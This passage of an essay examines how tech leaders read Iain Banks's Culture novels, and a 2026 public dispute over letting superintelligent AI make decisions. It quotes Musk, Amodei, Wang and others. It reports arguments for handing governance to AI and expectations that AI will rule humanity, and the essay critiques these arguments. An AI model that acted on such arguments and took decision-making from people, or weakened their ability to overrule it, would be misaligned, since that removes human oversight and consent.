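If every life counted equally and nothing else mattered, everyone alive today would be a negligible part of a total that included all the people who might exist later. Boucher and McAvan fear that people who think like this will sacrifice the living for those possible future people. The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show that haste or harm makes a large future population more likely. Someone who cared only about those future lives would have an enormous reason to be careful, because one reckless mistake could prevent all of them.

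Boucher and McAvan argue that a particular reading of Banks gives Silicon Valley's leaders a ready-made language for describing and defending what they are doing anyway. They write that the influence of science fiction is not "strictly determinative", and that these leaders are not simply trying to turn fiction into fact.

This claim is reasonable, but it needs an example of somebody using Banks in that way, which the paper does not provide. None of the executives it quotes mentions Special Circumstances or cites the Culture to excuse a particular harm. Its most specific evidence is the name of Musk's family office. The paper interprets this name to mean that Musk sees himself as a superior intellect who is beyond present-day morality and manipulates everyone else. He may see himself that way, but he may also have chosen the name because he enjoyed the book.

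The comparison also fits the novels poorly. The Culture was rich long before the events in them, and Special Circumstances did not make it so. Its agents do harm abroad, supposedly for the good of the people they interfere with. An AI company that put people out of work for the sake of later abundance would be asking them to make sacrifices for a society that does not exist yet. Banks's books offer no precedent for that, because he skipped the period in which people might have had to make such sacrifices.

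Boucher and McAvan are more persuasive about politics. They argue that the novels make it easy to imagine superintelligent systems governing on everyone's behalf, and therefore easy to overlook how people would keep any control. The extropians had mostly overlooked this question too.

### Warnings, plans and a socialist author

Charles Stross, the author of *Accelerando*, made a related complaint in 2023. Boucher and McAvan quote him saying that today's billionaires grew up on science fiction and have mistaken "cautionary tales" for a road map. He repeated a well-known joke in which a novelist invents the Torment Nexus as a warning, and a company proudly announces that it has built the Torment Nexus from the classic novel *Don't Create the Torment Nexus*.

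The joke fits some books better than others. Readers who saw *Accelerando* as an advertisement for the future missed that humanity goes extinct in it. But Banks called the Culture his "secular heaven" and did not write it as a warning, so a reader who would like to live there has understood him. Boucher and McAvan list Asimov, Heinlein and Neal Stephenson among the writers Stross named, but not Banks. They also quote the commentator Sam Freedman, who gives a nearly opposite explanation. He thinks technology leaders see the grim cyberpunk novels of the 1980s and 1990s as prophecies of a world they need to escape. On this view, they have recognised the warnings but taken them too literally.

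Banks's rich admirers are more likely to misread his politics. The journalist Constance Grady, whom the paper also quotes, called him "an odd choice for a bunch of tech billionaires", because he was a socialist who hated the super-rich. Ferguson adds that Banks backed the Scottish Socialist Party and cut up his passport in protest at the Iraq War.

Libertarians on the extropians' list liked the Culture before the billionaires did, and argued about whether they could have it without the socialism. The books offer such readers a society with no taxes, few rules and almost complete freedom to change one's body. Boucher and McAvan remark that life there resembles that of today's rich and famous, but without exploited workers. A reader who is already rich may simply imagine everyone else living the same way. And if machines could make more than anyone wanted, the quarrel between socialists and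 capitalists might seem out of date.

The two visions differ on ownership. Nobody owns the Culture's Minds, whereas an AI company owns its models and sells access to them. To reach the Culture's arrangement, the owners would have to give up what made them rich or have it taken from them. Musk describes a world without money but leaves out this step. Amodei at least admits that the present economic system would stop making sense, and says that society as a whole would have to discuss what should replace it.

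Admirers of the Culture can reply to most of this criticism that wanting a world without poverty or disease does not require accepting blackmail, secret wars or rule by machines. Putting a novel about a spy on a reading list does not mean endorsing what the spy does. Banks himself loved the Culture but was troubled by Special Circumstances.

The reply is fair to Bezos and Zuckerberg, and to Amodei as far as his essay goes. But a very attractive goal can make people less strict about how they reach it, even if they would never defend the method in general. An executive's answer when asked to justify a particular harm or risk can show whether this has happened. If he answers by describing the abundance to come, the goal is serving as an excuse, whether he got it from Banks or elsewhere.

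### Who decides?

In November 2026, AI executives argued publicly about how much people should let superintelligent machines decide. In the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported that many people at Anthropic think humanity should hand over some decision-making power to such systems. She also cited an old slide that came out during a lawsuit and described the company's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

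Supporters of letting AI take charge compare it to driverless cars. Once there is good evidence that machines drive more safely than people, it makes sense for people to drive less. If AI could prevent disasters better than any person, they argue, it would be irrational or even wrong to keep it from taking charge. But safety statistics, like the Culture's statistics on its interventions, are not evidence that people agreed to the arrangement.

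Mills quoted several of Amodei's earlier remarks, including his February comment about "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In another, he said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases even if they made worse decisions. She also cited the economy in which AIs distribute resources. Her description is accurate, but the essay presents this as one of several tentative ideas and also says that governments should keep control of economic policy.

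Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept "a 'handover' of society to AI", and Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. But Musk expects people to become "like pet Labradors". Banks had also compared the Culture's humans to pets, though he still wanted to live there. According to *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), a summary of Musk's July interview, Musk thinks humans will no longer be in control in ten years, though he has also backed technology to help human brains keep up.

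Amodei replied the same day. According to Castro, he called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said that AI must remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He said he opposes letting AI govern society but often favours letting it complete a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he had not addressed his previous remarks on the subject.

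In Mills's follow-up, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026), Amodei also accuses rival executives of repeating slogans such as "AI should be just a tool" while building much the same products. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, agreed with him, according to Constantin's *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (2026). The executives all had commercial interests at stake, and Anthropic had gone public only the week before.

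Castro reports that Amodei also said no gain in efficiency or security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". By that principle, the Culture would be wrong to do what it does to Azad in the novel he admires, however much better off the Azadians are afterwards.

His distinction between governing and doing tasks is useful, but it may not hold for long. A hospital could let an AI decide which patients to treat first, and a ministry could let one decide which research to fund. Each would be handing over a task, but together such decisions are a large part of government. People can keep formal control after they have lost the practical ability to overrule the machine. The official in Asimov's story still thought of his Machine as "only a tool", and the Culture's citizens still vote.

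Some of the people building AI already expect it to rule humanity. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reports that an employee of a leading AI company told her he didn't prefer permanent rule by a hopefully benevolent AI, but saw no other option once superintelligence arrived. She also quotes Scott Alexander, who would let a godlike AI arrange the world as it saw fit if people were satisfied that it shared their aims. Teslo asks how they could ever establish that, and how most of humanity would consent.

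None of this necessarily came from Banks. In *The Science Fictional Politics of Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Finn (2026) traces part of today's debate to speculative fiction in general, but companies that sell increasingly capable agents would have to decide how much to let those agents do even if nobody had written a novel about it. Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 90% of its code in September. Amodei wants people to keep supervising AI as it helps build its successors, which they can do only while they can check the work for themselves and stop it.
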